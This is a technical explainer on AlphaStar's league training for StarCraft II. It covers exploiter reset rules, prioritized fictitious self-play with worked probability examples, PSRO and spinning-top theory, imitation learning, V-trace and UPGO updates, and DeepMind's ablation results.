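| Deadline for main exploiters | 4 billion steps | About 4 billion steps | Two phases |
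| Main exploiter returns to older copies below | 20% | 10% | A value the user sets |

The user also chooses the length of a phase. A comment in the code suggests about 1 billion steps, which would match the paper's deadline for main agents and league exploiters, but main exploiters would need phases twice as long. The settings in DI-engine's *one vs one league* define a strong win rate as 70%. As in the paper, the toolkit never resets main agents, always resets main exploiters, and by default resets league exploiters with a probability of 25%.

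The paper is also slightly inconsistent. In its main text, main exploiters play only against the current main agents, but the methods section adds the practice games against older copies. It gives two conditions for using the older copies, a coin toss and a win rate below 20%, but doesn't make clear whether both must hold or either is enough. DI-engine's programmers dropped the coin toss and kept the threshold.

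The size of the league gives some indication of which deadlines DeepMind used. In one of the paper's charts, copy number 40 of the main agents appears on day 20. If the numbering runs separately for each race, each main agent was copied about every 12 hours, close to the 11 hours that 2 billion steps should take. At that pace, the deadlines in the text would produce 88 copies of each main agent and league exploiter and 44 of each main exploiter, or 924 in total, which is near the reported figure of almost 900. A deadline of 4 billion steps for every agent would produce only about 530, and the rest would have to be copies made before the deadline.

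The count therefore fits the text better, although early copies could make the other version fit too. If the text is right, most exploiters seem to have entered the league because they reached their time limit. Every exploiter that reached its 70% mark early would have added to the 924, and the league ended up with slightly fewer.

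## Choosing opponents: prioritized fictitious self-play

By the end of the run, the coordinator could match each learner against almost 900 frozen copies as well as the current main agents. Picking every copy equally often, as fictitious self-play does, would have wasted most of the games on opponents that had become too weak. Vinyals and colleagues therefore set how often a learner met each copy based on the learner's win rate against it. They called this method prioritized fictitious self-play, or PFSP.

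### The rule and its two weightings

For every frozen copy B that a learner may meet, the coordinator takes from the payoff matrix the learner's estimated chance of beating it, x_B. The learner then meets B with probability

```
f(x_B) / (sum of f(x_C) over all candidates C)
```

The function f turns a win chance into a weight. If f is constant, every copy is equally likely and the rule is plain fictitious self-play. DeepMind used two other functions:

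```
f_hard(x) = (1 - x)^p
f_var(x)  = x(1 - x)
```

The default function, f_hard, weights each opponent by the learner's chance of losing to it, raised to a power p greater than zero. The learner plays most often against the opponents that beat it most often, and a larger p concentrates its games further on the hardest ones. The AlphaStar paper's text does not specify p, while DI-engine sets it to 2.

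f_var gives the most weight to an opponent that the learner beats half the time and none to one that it always or never beats. Its formula, x(1 − x), is the variance of a result that counts 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so f_var favours the games whose outcome is hardest to predict. DeepMind used it for main exploiters and struggling main agents.

The table applies the rule to a learner that beats its four possible opponents 95%, 70%, 50% and 20% of the time. For f_hard with p = 2, the weights are 0.0025, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.9825. The hardest opponent therefore gets 0.64/0.9825, or 65%, of the games.

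| Chance of beating the opponent | Uniform choice | f_hard, p = 1/2 | f_hard, p = 2 | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 9% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 70% | 25% | 23% | 9% | 31% |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 37% |
| 20% | 25% | 38% | 65% | 24% |

Preferring hard opponents hinders a learner that has just been reset. Suppose a main exploiter beats four copies of a main agent, from oldest to newest, in 80%, 50%, 10% and 0.1% of games. Under f_hard with p = 2, it would play 48% of its games against the newest copy and 39% against the second newest, and lose nearly all of them. Under f_var, it would play half its games against the copy it beats half the time, 32% against the oldest, and only one in 500 against the newest. As the exploiter improves, f_var automatically shifts its games towards newer copies.

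An opponent that the learner beats every time has a weight of zero under either function, so it is never drawn. This saves games, but without new games the learner's record won't show if it starts losing to that opponent again. DeepMind ran additional evaluation games to keep the payoff matrix current, so such an opponent could return to the draw. A developer without spare machines can build a safeguard into the sampling rule instead. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) describes a learner that uses the f_var weights but mixes in a 10% uniform share. It estimates each win rate from the last 32 games, assuming beforehand that every win rate is equally likely, so 32 wins out of 32 count as 97% and no weight reaches zero.

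### One exploiter among a hundred opponents

The argument for f_hard is that it makes a main agent play often against the rare opponents that beat it. Suppose a main agent has 100 frozen copies to play. It beats 99 of them 90% of the time, but loses to the other, an exploiter, 90% of the time. Uniform choice gives the exploiter 1% of the games. Under f_hard with p = 2, the ordinary copies weigh 0.01 each, or 0.99 in total, and the exploiter weighs 0.81, so it gets 45% of the games. Under f_var it would also get 1%, because x(1 − x) is the same at 10% as at 90%.

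The exploiter's share of games shrinks as the main agent learns to beat it. The share falls to 20% once the main agent wins half of its games against the exploiter, to 4% when it wins 80%, and to 1% when it wins 90%. At that point the exploiter is chosen as often as each of the other opponents.

The example is a little too favourable to the rule, since some of a main agent's opponents are recent copies of itself and nearly as strong. If the main agent beats ten of the 99 only 55% of the time, the exploiter's share drops from 45% to 22%. The exponent matters even more, because with p = 1/2 in the original example, the exploiter's share is only 3%. The PFSP agents in *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built around a simple fighting game, use this exponent and meet saved copies in only a fifth of their games. With those settings, the exploiter in the example would appear in about 0.6% of all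 games, less often than under fictitious self-play. This matters less in that benchmark, because the saved opponents are all the agents' own past copies, not exploiters. But "PFSP" in a later paper may mean something much closer to self-play than AlphaStar's version.

### Who each learner plays

The three kinds of agent combine these ingredients differently.

| Learner | Share of games | Opponents | Weighting |
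|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% | Current main agents (self-play) | None |
| | 50% | All frozen copies | f_hard |
| | 15% | Past main exploiters, and forgotten copies of main agents that it can no longer beat | PFSP |
| Main exploiter | Normally all | Current main agents | None |
| | Part or all, while it wins under 20% | Frozen copies of main agents | f_var |
| League exploiter | 100% | All frozen copies | f_hard |

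Of a main agent's 16,000 simultaneous matches, about 5,600 are therefore self-play, 8,000 are PFSP games against the whole league, and 2,400 are reserved for forgotten copies and strong exploiters. If there are none, the agent uses the 2,400 for more self-play. The exploiter from the example would also qualify for the reserved matches. If it got all of them in addition to its 45% of the PFSP games, it would take up about 6,000 matches, or 37% of the agent's training.

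DI-engine's code shows one way to fill the reserved share. It first checks whether the current main agent wins fewer than 30% of its games against any past main exploiter, and if so, it draws an opponent from that group with f_hard. Otherwise it looks for a past copy of a main agent that the current one beats less than 70% of the time. If it finds none, it falls back on self-play.

Taken literally, the 70% test almost always finds a copy that qualifies, because the newest copy is nearly as strong as the learner. A copy is meaningfully forgotten if it is harder to beat than one made after it. DI-engine has a routine that checks for this by discarding the newest copies as long as the win rate falls steadily from older to newer, so that copies remain only if an older one is harder to beat than a younger one. The programmers left the routine switched off and asked in a comment whether the copies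 arrive in the right order. Without it, much of the reserved share probably goes to recent copies, which is close to ordinary self-play.

In DI-engine, a main agent counts as struggling when its win rate against another current main agent is 30% or lower. The three races progress at different speeds, so the Zerg agent, for example, may lose badly to the current Protoss agent. DI-engine then replaces the self-play opponent with older copies of that opponent, chosen with f_var. It does the same for a main exploiter, separately for each opponent, so the exploiter can practise against old Protoss copies while already playing the current Terran agent.

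Vinyals and colleagues don't mention any such help for league exploiters, which makes a reset late in the run especially hard on them. Under f_hard with p = 2, an opponent that wins 99% of its games against the learner has a weight of 0.98, and one that wins 99.9% has a weight of 0.998. A freshly reset league exploiter would therefore meet hundreds of copies it almost never beats about equally often, and the few beatable ones less often. This may be partly why DeepMind reset league exploiters only a quarter of the time.

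### Four ways of choosing opponents compared

DeepMind tested the choice of opponents in an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component to see what it contributes. The test was much smaller than the real league, with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, only main agents, and 10 billion steps of training (about 56 hours, or 5% of a main agent's training in the full run).

Each resulting agent then played 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents. The set contained 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, such as a cannon rush, plus the first 20 Protoss main agents and the first 20 Protoss league exploiters from the full league. On this experiment's Elo scale, which starts from a bot that never acts, the built-in Elite bot is rated 603. DeepMind measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

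| Method | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play (FSP) | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play (SP) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Replacing uniform choice with PFSP added 130 points, which corresponds to winning about 58% of games against the uniform version. Forgetting stayed the same, so the gain came from spending games on opponents the agent could still learn from, as the argument about wasted games predicts. In a more detailed comparison, Vinyals and colleagues found that PFSP also produced a stronger population than FSP and a less exploitable solution.

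Self-play beat both by a wide margin. Its 246-point Elo lead over PFSP means winning about 65% of games. A self-play opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner, and in a short run this evidently helped more than variety. But the self-play agent's lowest win rate against past versions averaged 46%, so it typically lost more than half its games to at least one of them, a weakness that barely affected its Elo rating.

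Mixing the two kept the strength of self-play without the forgetting. The jump from 46% to 71% is the clearest result in the table. The 21-point Elo gain over pure self-play is less certain, as it amounts to winning 51% of games. Sampling error can shift a rating based on 11,000 games by roughly 8 points, and DeepMind published only one rating per method, so the variation between runs is unknown. Even an agent that forgets nothing would score well below 100% on the measure of forgetting, because the newest past version is always close to the learner in strength. The values of 69%, 70% and 71% are too close to rank the three methods that play past versions.

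This experiment also had no exploiters, so it did not test the strongest argument for f_hard, which is that it picks out a rare and dangerous opponent from among many others. Main agents on their own seldom produce that situation. DeepMind did not compare the even split with the proportions used in the league, which were 35%, 50% and 15%. In a separate experiment, it tested adding exploiters while holding PFSP and self-play fixed.

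Later comparisons on other games fit the result for self-play. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that, in this card game, agents trained against their current version did better in all three tests than agents trained against saved versions. With one learning algorithm, for example, their win rate in the hardest test was 43.5%, compared with 40.6% for the others. The study attributes this to saved opponents adding diversity but weakening the pressure to adapt. Its tests used fixed opponents, as DeepMind's Elo did, so they would not have revealed much forgetting. The test in *Syllabus* (2024), a software library for training curricula, was weaker still. Self-play, FSP and PFSP did equally well in a game of laser tag, but the only test opponent moved at random, and each learner saved a copy of itself only every 800 updates in a run of 4,000.

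### From the average opponent to the worst one

An agent trained by fictitious self-play maximises its average win rate, which is 89.2% in the example with 100 opponents. If the main agent learned to win half its games against the exploiter, the average would rise by 0.4 points. It would rise by about as much if the agent improved from 90% to 90.4% against the 99 others, which is probably easier. Ignoring the exploiter therefore lowers the agent's average very little, even though any human who copied the exploiter's strategy would beat it.

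Max-min optimisation instead maximises the lowest win rate, here the 10% against the exploiter, so gains against other opponents don't count while that win rate is the lowest. Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation of max-min, and call the objective of fictitious self-play "max–avg".

Reinforcement learning pushes up the win rate against each opponent roughly in proportion to how often that opponent appears. If opponent B appears in proportion to (1 − x_B)^p, the learner therefore moves in the direction that reduces the sum of (1 − x_B)^(p+1) over all opponents. With p = 0, this is the sum of the loss rates, and minimizing it is the same as maximizing the average win rate. With p = 2, it is the sum of the cubes of the loss rates. In the example, cutting the exploiter's wins from 90% to 80% lowers that sum by 0.22, while winning every game against the other 99 opponents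 lowers it by only 0.10. As p grows, the largest loss rate dominates the sum, and the objective approaches max-min.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how close the approximation comes. Suppose a league has two frozen copies that always play rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, and a tie counts as half a win. With uniform choice, half the opponents play rock, so the learner does best by always playing paper, which loses every game to scissors. With f_hard and p = 2, the learner settles on paper 44% of the time, rock 33% and scissors 23%. It wins 61% against the rock copies and 45% against each of the others. The two rock copies together then get as many games as the paper copy or the scissors copy, so the learner can't gain by changing its mixture. With p = 10, its lowest win rate would be 49%. The true max-min solution is to play each move equally often and win 50%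 against everyone.

Duplicates like the extra rock occur in any real league because the coordinator saves main agents on a fixed schedule, whether or not they have changed. Choosing opponents uniformly therefore favours styles with many copies. PFSP reduces this bias but doesn't remove it when p is moderate.

### Where the guarantees end

Fictitious play is guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium on average in two-player zero-sum games. Vinyals and colleagues extended it to a non-uniform mixture of opponents. They justify the extension with the max-min argument and their experiments, but do not prove that it converges.

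Even with uniform weights, the guarantee would not apply to AlphaStar, because a main agent never finishes learning even an approximate best response of the kind Heinrich and Silver relied on. The coordinator copies the agent on a schedule while the same network keeps training, so nobody knows how far each copy was from the best response to the opponents it had faced.

Those opponents also change while the agent is learning. The PFSP weights change whenever its win rates do, and at least 35% of its games are against current main agents, which are also learning. The theory describes a learner that responds to a known record of past play, but a main agent responds to a mixture that depends on its own progress.

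The most practical difference is that the guarantee covers the average of all strategies played so far, while DeepMind sent only the last network for each race to play people. A single network could in principle play an even mixture by randomising its choices. But against any fixed set of opponents, at least one best response does not randomise, so training to win creates no lasting incentive to keep the strategy balanced. Other parts of the training, above all a penalty for straying from human-like play, had to preserve some variety.

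### Policy-Space Response Oracles

Two years before the league, another group at DeepMind had published a framework in which the choice of opponents is an interchangeable part. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, called it Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). A policy is a complete strategy, such as a trained network, and an oracle is a procedure that finds a response to given opponents. PSRO works in rounds:

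1. Each player starts with a single policy that acts at random.
2. The existing policies play one another, and the results fill a payoff table.
3. A program called a meta-strategy solver turns the table into a probability for each policy.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy against opponents drawn with these probabilities.
5. The new policy joins the set, and the procedure returns to step 2.

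Several older methods differ only in step 3. If the solver puts all the weight on the newest finished policy, PSRO becomes a chain of best responses. If it weights all past policies equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play. If it calculates the Nash equilibrium of the table, PSRO becomes the double oracle algorithm, which reaches an equilibrium of the full game in two-player zero-sum games with exact best responses. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm must first add every strategy.

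Zhang and colleagues list PFSP as another solver of this kind, and note that OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2, used a similar rule. However, a Nash solver bases its weights on how the finished policies do against one another, whereas PFSP bases them on how the current learner does against each policy. For example, an old cannon rush that the best main agents can stop wins too rarely to be part of the league's equilibrium, so a learner that trained only against the equilibrium would never face it. Under f_hard, a learner that cannot stop the rush faces it often.

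Lanctot and colleagues warned that a policy trained with the Nash solver responds only to equilibrium strategies, so it cannot generalise to parts of the game that those strategies never reach. In their view, fictitious play ignores how good the opponents are and may produce the same response repeatedly. As a compromise, they gave every policy in the set a minimum probability of being chosen.

They tested the idea on a laser-tag game in which two agents move through a small, partly visible maze and score a point for hitting the other twice with a light beam. They trained pairs of agents together by ordinary reinforcement learning, repeated this changing only the random seed, and had agents from different runs play each other. The average score was 34% lower than with the original partners on the smallest map and 72% lower on the largest, because the agents had adapted to the partners they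 trained with. A parallel version of PSRO with ten levels of policies cut these losses to 5.5% and 15%.

The experiment is also relevant to AlphaStar's use of a single network. The figures above are for the whole mixture of policies. When Lanctot and colleagues used only the highest-level policy, the loss rose from 5.5% to 14.7% on the small map and from 8.2% to 27% on the middle one. They concluded that the mixture was important. On the largest map, however, the single policy did slightly better, with a loss of 11.8% instead of 15%.

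Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with Heinrich and Silver's neural version of fictitious play in Leduc poker, a six-card game. PSRO improved faster at first and won more from weak fixed opponents, but its progress levelled off and fictitious play ended up harder to exploit. They suspect this happened because fictitious play learns an average strategy for every situation in the game, while PSRO chooses one complete policy at the start of each game and sticks to it. They describe the result as a trade-off between reaching a safe equilibrium and exploiting varied opponents.

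Like PSRO, the AlphaStar league has a payoff table, a growing set of frozen policies and approximate best responses. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the league also gives those responses specific targets, through PFSP and the exploiters. Lanctot and colleagues had identified a problem with PSRO, that each new policy may have to relearn basic skills from scratch. The league avoids this because even a reset exploiter starts from the supervised agent.

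*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares five methods on a fighting game in which both players control the same character, and its results suggest that the league's extra agents require much more training. Two methods without a population levelled off, while FSP, PSRO and a league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters per side kept improving. The league finished with Elo ratings of 1,682 and 1,503 for the left and right player, but it trained for about 640 million steps, against about 250 million for PSRO. It is therefore unclear how much of the league's performance came from the roles and how much from the additional training.

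### How many opponents a league needs

Neither PFSP nor PSRO specifies how many opponents are enough. The best-known theoretical answer comes from Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They hypothesized that the games people like to play are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and the width at each height is the number of styles that beat one another in circles. There are few ways to play extremely badly, many ways to be mediocre, and few ways to be excellent.

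The middle of the top is enormously wide in StarCraft. Czarnecki and colleagues reason that a player can send 36,000 bits of information in ten minutes through harmless moves, such as tiny rotations 60 times a second, while still being able to win or lose. Strategies could use these bits to identify themselves by number, then win or lose according to any chosen table of results. The game therefore contains cycles of at least 2^36,000 strategies. No sensible player would use such strategies, but the proof rules out training an agent against every possible style.

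Czarnecki and colleagues prove their result on population size for a simplified model in which strategies fall into layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. A population of fixed size improves by replacing one member at a time with a new strategy that beats every current member. This process reaches the top if the population is at least as large as the layer of its strongest member, provided that this member is already above the widest layer. If all members are below the widest layer, the population must be at least as large as that layer. The process works because a newcomer that beats everyone can't belong to a lower layer than the best member. It may come from the same layer, but only a limited number of times before the population covers that layer, and the next newcomer must then come from a higher one.

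Real games don't have such tidy layers, so the paper also gives a version that groups strategies by equilibrium. The first group contains the strategies used in the game's Nash equilibrium. Removing them and solving the remaining game gives the second group, and so on. If the population contains all of one group, any strategy that beats every member must belong to a stronger group, because no strategy in the same group or a weaker one can do that.

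Both results fit several of DeepMind's choices. A league that begins with imitation of human play starts high on the spinning top, where it needs fewer opponents. Exploiters widen the range of styles at the current level, and Czarnecki and colleagues cite them as an attempt to cover the cycles there. The proofs also require a newcomer to beat every member, which is the max-min standard that f_hard approximates.

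The paper's experiments are less strict. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 strategies from each of several simple games, including Connect Four and tic-tac-toe, and replaced the oldest member of the population with a strategy that beat the others on average. Small populations kept cycling among strategies. Above a critical size, training reached the best strategies in almost all the games, as the hypothesis predicts. No population size was enough in an artificial game made up entirely of cycles, while a single opponent was enough in a fully transitive game.

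This does not tell a developer how many copies to keep. Czarnecki and colleagues admit that there is no simple way to find the size of the widest layer without searching the whole game, and a developer who could do that would not need a league. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) describes a test of the claim with data from real chess games. The smallest population that worked did not always match the size of the largest group, partly because covering one whole group does not ensure that later steps will cover stronger ones.

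The evidence from StarCraft is indirect. Czarnecki and colleagues included the payoff matrix of AlphaStar's 900 players, and it looks like a spinning top. They caution that it shows the game only as AlphaStar's training explored it. The weakest players are at the bottom partly because every later agent had trained to beat them. The theory also requires coverage of different styles, so the number of players means little, since dozens of successive copies of one main agent may amount to a single style.

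## Training each agent from human replays and game results

All twelve learners train first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, whichever opponent the coordinator picks. Imitation continues to constrain the agents during reinforcement learning, and this affects which weaknesses an exploiter is likely to find.

### Imitating people

DeepMind trained one network per race on a public collection of 971,000 anonymized replays from players with an MMR above 3,500, the top 22%. A replay records every order both players gave, so the training procedure can reconstruct what a player saw at any moment and what they did next. The network receives the same view and outputs a probability for each part of the action, such as what to do, with which units and where. Training makes the human's choice more probable.

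People open the game in many different ways, and a network that learned only the average of them would play none of them well. DeepMind therefore gave the network a summary of the game it was imitating, called the statistic z, so that it could learn which actions go with which plan. The statistic lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared at any point in the game. In 10% of cases DeepMind set z to zero, so the network also learned to play without a given plan.

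Vinyals and colleagues only briefly describe how they trained agents to imitate human replays. Han and colleagues found that direct imitation worked badly. Their agent, which played only Zerg, beat the built-in Elite bot in 68% of games. Most recorded steps are routine, so they sampled idle steps and generic right-click orders much less often and rare actions up to ten times as often, which raised the win rate to 85%.

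DeepMind then fine-tuned the agents on a much smaller set of 16,000 games, all won by players above 6,200 MMR. This raised the Protoss agent's win rate against the Elite bot from 87% to 96%. DeepMind (2019) put that bot at around gold level, the third-lowest of the seven human leagues. On Battle.net, the supervised agents reached 3,947 MMR with Terran, 3,607 with Protoss and 3,544 with Zerg, which placed them on average above 84% of ranked players.

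That is near the bottom of the range of players they had imitated, and far below the experts whose wins they were trained on last. This is probably because imitation teaches one decision at a time. A small mistake leads to a slightly unusual position, where the replays give less guidance, and such mistakes add up over more than a thousand steps.

### The machines behind one learner

Each learner's 16,000 simultaneous matches ran on about 150 CPUs with 28 cores each. Sixteen third-generation TPUs calculated the agent's moves in these matches, and another sixteen used the recorded games to adjust its weights. The league's twelve learners therefore used 384 TPUs. Han and colleagues put the total at 3,072 TPU cores, 50,400 CPU cores and 192,000 simultaneous matches. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* gives 128,000 CPU cores, but multiplying DeepMind's figures for one learner by twelve gives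 the lower number.

The learning chips processed game fragments in batches of 512, at about 50,000 steps a second, and used each fragment twice. Over 44 days, each learner processed roughly 95 billion different steps, equal to 60 million ten-minute games, which would take a person more than 1,100 years to play without a break.

The machines that play the games fetch new weights only every ten seconds, and the game fragments they produce wait in memory before the learner uses them. The learner therefore trains on games played by a slightly older version of the agent. This is called off-policy learning, and much of the update's complexity comes from it.

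### Learning from wins and losses

An agent receives a reward only when the game ends: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It is hard to tell from the result alone which actions in a long game deserve credit, so a second part of the network, the value function, predicts the result from each position. If the prediction rises after an action, the action was probably good, and the update makes it more likely, while a fall makes it less likely.

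The value function learns its predictions from the same games. Its training target could be the final result, which is accurate but depends on everything that happened afterwards, including luck, or its own prediction a moment later, which is steadier but may be wrong. TD(λ) uses a blend of the two, and the number λ sets how much weight the final result gets.

V-trace corrects for learning from games that an older version of the agent played. It weights each action by the current agent's probability of choosing it divided by the older version's probability, up to a maximum of 1. If the older version attacked with a probability of 40% and the current one would do so with 10%, the action gets a weight of 0.25. To credit an action for something that happened many steps later, V-trace multiplies the weights of all the steps in between. Even if each weight is 0.9, only 0.5% of the credit is left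 after 50 steps.

This loss is often needless in StarCraft, where many different actions have nearly the same effect. Two versions of an agent may send a worker to slightly different spots beside the same mineral field, and V-trace treats these as different actions. DeepMind reduced the problem by applying the correction separately to the action's type, its delay and its remaining details. It also trained the value function without the correction, which made the function's predictions steadier but introduced some bias.

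The third component, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), was new. It gives an agent credit for the good stretches of a game that it went on to spoil. For the action at step t, UPGO calculates a return G_t:

```
G_t = r_t + G_(t+1)       if Q(s_(t+1), a_(t+1)) ≥ V(s_(t+1))
G_t = r_t + V(s_(t+1))    otherwise
```

Here r_t is the reward at step t, V(s) is the predicted result in position s, and Q(s, a) is the predicted result after taking action a there. The return G_t uses the real game's rewards until the first later action that turned out worse than predicted, and the predicted result V from that point on. The action at step t becomes more likely if G_t is higher than V(s_t) and less likely if it is lower. Updates from old games get the same capped weight as in V-trace.

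The following example, with invented numbers, shows the last four decisions of a lost game.

| What the agent does | Predicted result beforehand | Adjustment if only the final result counts | Adjustment under UPGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds another base in time | 0.0 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Builds the right units | 0.1 | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| Attacks up a ramp and loses the army | 0.4 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Retreats too late and loses | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

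If the agent learned only from the final result, it would learn to avoid all four actions, including the two good ones. UPGO encourages the good ones and still discourages the attack and the retreat. This should be particularly useful to an exploiter that has just been reset and loses nearly every game, although DeepMind did not test that case.

During training, the value function uses the opponent's view of the game as well as the agent's. Suppose the opponent secretly builds Dark Templars. With only the agent's view, the value function would predict an even game until they arrived, and the sudden drop in its prediction would count against whatever the agent was doing at that moment. With both views, the prediction falls when the opponent starts the plan. The agent still chooses its actions using only what it can see, and it does not need the value function to play. A match requires only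 55 million of AlphaStar's 139 million weights.

DeepMind measured these components by training a Protoss agent against a fixed, even mixture of the first ten Protoss league exploiters. With V-trace alone, the agent won 49% of its games on average. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%. Removing the opponent's information from the value function cut the full method's win rate to 22%. This test resembles an exploiter's task, which is also to learn to beat particular opponents, so the exploiters very likely depended on these components as much as the main agents did.

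### Three ties to human play

DeepMind started every agent from the supervised agent's weights, which was one of three ways it kept the agents close to human play during reinforcement learning. Exploiters return to those weights when they are reset.

Training also penalizes the agents for departing from the supervised agent. At each step, the penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities that the two networks assign to the possible actions. DeepMind used the same measure to compare the network with people in the imitation stage. An agent can still adopt an unusual strategy if the strategy wins often enough to outweigh the penalty. But the penalty discourages it from dropping human habits that don't hurt its results, which preserves skills it would otherwise forget.

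The main agents also receive rewards for following a plan. The training procedure draws a z at random from the human games and compares it with what the agent builds. For the opening, it counts the changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the one in z (the edit distance). For the rest of the game, it counts the entries that differ between the two lists of units, buildings, effects and upgrades. Each type of reward has its own value function and is active only 25% of the time, so winning remains the main objective. In other games the main agent receives no z and chooses its own strategy, as it did in DeepMind's matches against people.

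A main agent that learned only from wins might settle on two or three openings. The rewards for following z make it keep practising many others, so one network can play many strategies. DeepMind created its 17 test opponents in the same way, fixing z to a particular strategy for each.

### What human data contributed

DeepMind tested the three ties in the same small setup it had used to compare ways of choosing opponents. In the table, each row below the supervised agent adds one tie to the row above. The table also includes the built-in bots for comparison.

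| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in Elite bot | 603 |
| Supervised agent, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised agent's weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following z | 1,540 |

Without human data, 56 hours of training produced an agent weaker than the game's "very easy" bot. Starting from the supervised agent was essential, but the gains from reinforcement learning then depended mostly on the penalty. With the starting weights alone, the agent gained 84 points over pure imitation, which corresponds to winning 55% of games against the imitation agent. The penalty added 380 points. This may be because an agent without it soon loses much of what it learned from people, before it finds anything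 better. The rewards for z added another 140 points, which corresponds to winning 59% of games against the version without them.

These conversions are rough. By the same formula, the supervised agent's lead over the Elite bot implies a 70% win rate, but the fine-tuned Protoss agent won 96% of its games against that bot.

The experiment also favours human data in two ways. The training was short, which most disadvantages an agent that has to discover everything for itself. And every agent in the test set descended from the supervised agent, with 17 of them trained to follow strategies taken from human games, so an agent that has practised human strategies should do well against them. The gap between 149 and 936 is too large for either bias to explain at this scale of training, but the value of the penalty and of z over 44 days is less certain.

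### What this means for the exploiters

DeepMind argued that the game is so large that, without prior knowledge from human data, agents would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies, even with a league of exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues add that human data prepares the agents for the human opponents they will eventually face.

*Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) argues that AlphaStar relies on too much human knowledge. In Liu's view, the rewards for z push an agent to imitate a player instead of looking for new tactics, and the penalty stabilizes training but reduces exploration. Liu also doubts that the method would carry over to other problems, because choosing what goes into z required knowledge of StarCraft. Liu compares AlphaStar with DeepMind's Go programs, where AlphaGo learned from human games and its successor AlphaGo Zero beat it without them.

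The comparison with Go is weak because Go offers at most 361 moves at a time and Go programs could search ahead. But Liu's point about exploration fits how the method works, and it has a consequence for exploiters that neither side states. What follows is an inference from the training rules.

An exploiter starts with the strategies that the supervised agent already plays. A main exploiter plays on the order of two million games before its deadline, so if the supervised agent uses a certain attack in one game out of a thousand, the exploiter tries it about 2,000 times, and reinforcement learning can strengthen it if it works. An attack that requires ten unusual decisions in a row, each of which the supervised agent makes once in a hundred opportunities, would come up by chance once in 10^20 games. The exploiter can learn such an attack only gradually, and only if partial versions of it already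 win more often, while the penalty discourages each step. Exploiters should therefore find human-like attacks quickly and rarely find attacks that are far from anything people do.

Han and colleagues offer some support for the first half of this claim. They noted that AlphaStar's league exploiters kept getting stronger throughout the run despite being reset to the supervised agent every two days or so, and concluded that an exploiter starting from there can catch up with the main agents within a single period. Nobody has measured the second half. DeepMind's experiment on human data included no exploiters, and two professional players' impressions on DeepMind's website suggest the opposite. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, who had advised the team, called AlphaStar's strategies and style "entirely its own", and MaNa also said it had developed strategies unlike those of human players. However, they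 were describing the main agents, and a style can combine elements of human play in unusual ways.

Liu's two complaints do not apply equally to exploiters. Exploiters are subject to the penalty, but only the main agents were rewarded for following z, so an exploiter was free to choose any strategy. The available evidence suggests that this freedom did not help, as it should have if z mainly discouraged exploration. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suspect that a free search through all strategies becomes hopeless once the main agents are strong. When they gave each exploiter a randomly chosen z from a human game to follow until its next reset, the narrower search helped the exploiters find more weaknesses,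 and the main agent became more robust.

Distance from human play does not explain every weakness that the exploiters failed to remove. Grandmaster players later beat AlphaStar with cannon rushes, a strategy that was in the human data from the start.

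## Measuring what the exploiters added

DeepMind tested the exploiters by training three leagues that differed only in their members. One contained only main agents, another added main exploiters, and a third added both main exploiters and league exploiters. The experiment used the same small setup as the tests of matchmaking and human data (one map, Protoss against Protoss, 10 billion steps). DeepMind rated each league's main agents against the same test opponents and scored each league as a whole by its relative population performance (RPP), which measures how well the best mixture of one league's members does against the best mixture of another's.

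| League | Elo of the main agents | Gain | RPP of the whole league |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | +153 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | +131 | 62% |

Each kind of exploiter added about as many Elo points as the rewards for following human plans (140), and far more than mixing PFSP into pure self-play (21). The exploiters' gains are much larger than the sampling error of roughly 8 points per rating.

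### What a rating gain is worth

DeepMind's Elo scale differs from the one chess players use. In chess, a player who leads by d points is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. Vinyals and colleagues replace the 10 with e (about 2.718), so the same lead gives a lower expected score. They also give an approximation, Φ(d/400), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. It fits their formula badly, giving an 84% chance of winning for a 400-point lead where the formula gives 73%. The two would roughly agree if the approximation's divisor were 680.

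| Comparison of main agents | Gap | DeepMind's formula | Its bell-curve approximation | Chess formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With main exploiters vs. without exploiters | 153 | 59% | 65% | 71% |
| With both kinds vs. with main exploiters only | 131 | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| With both kinds vs. without exploiters | 284 | 67% | 76% | 84% |

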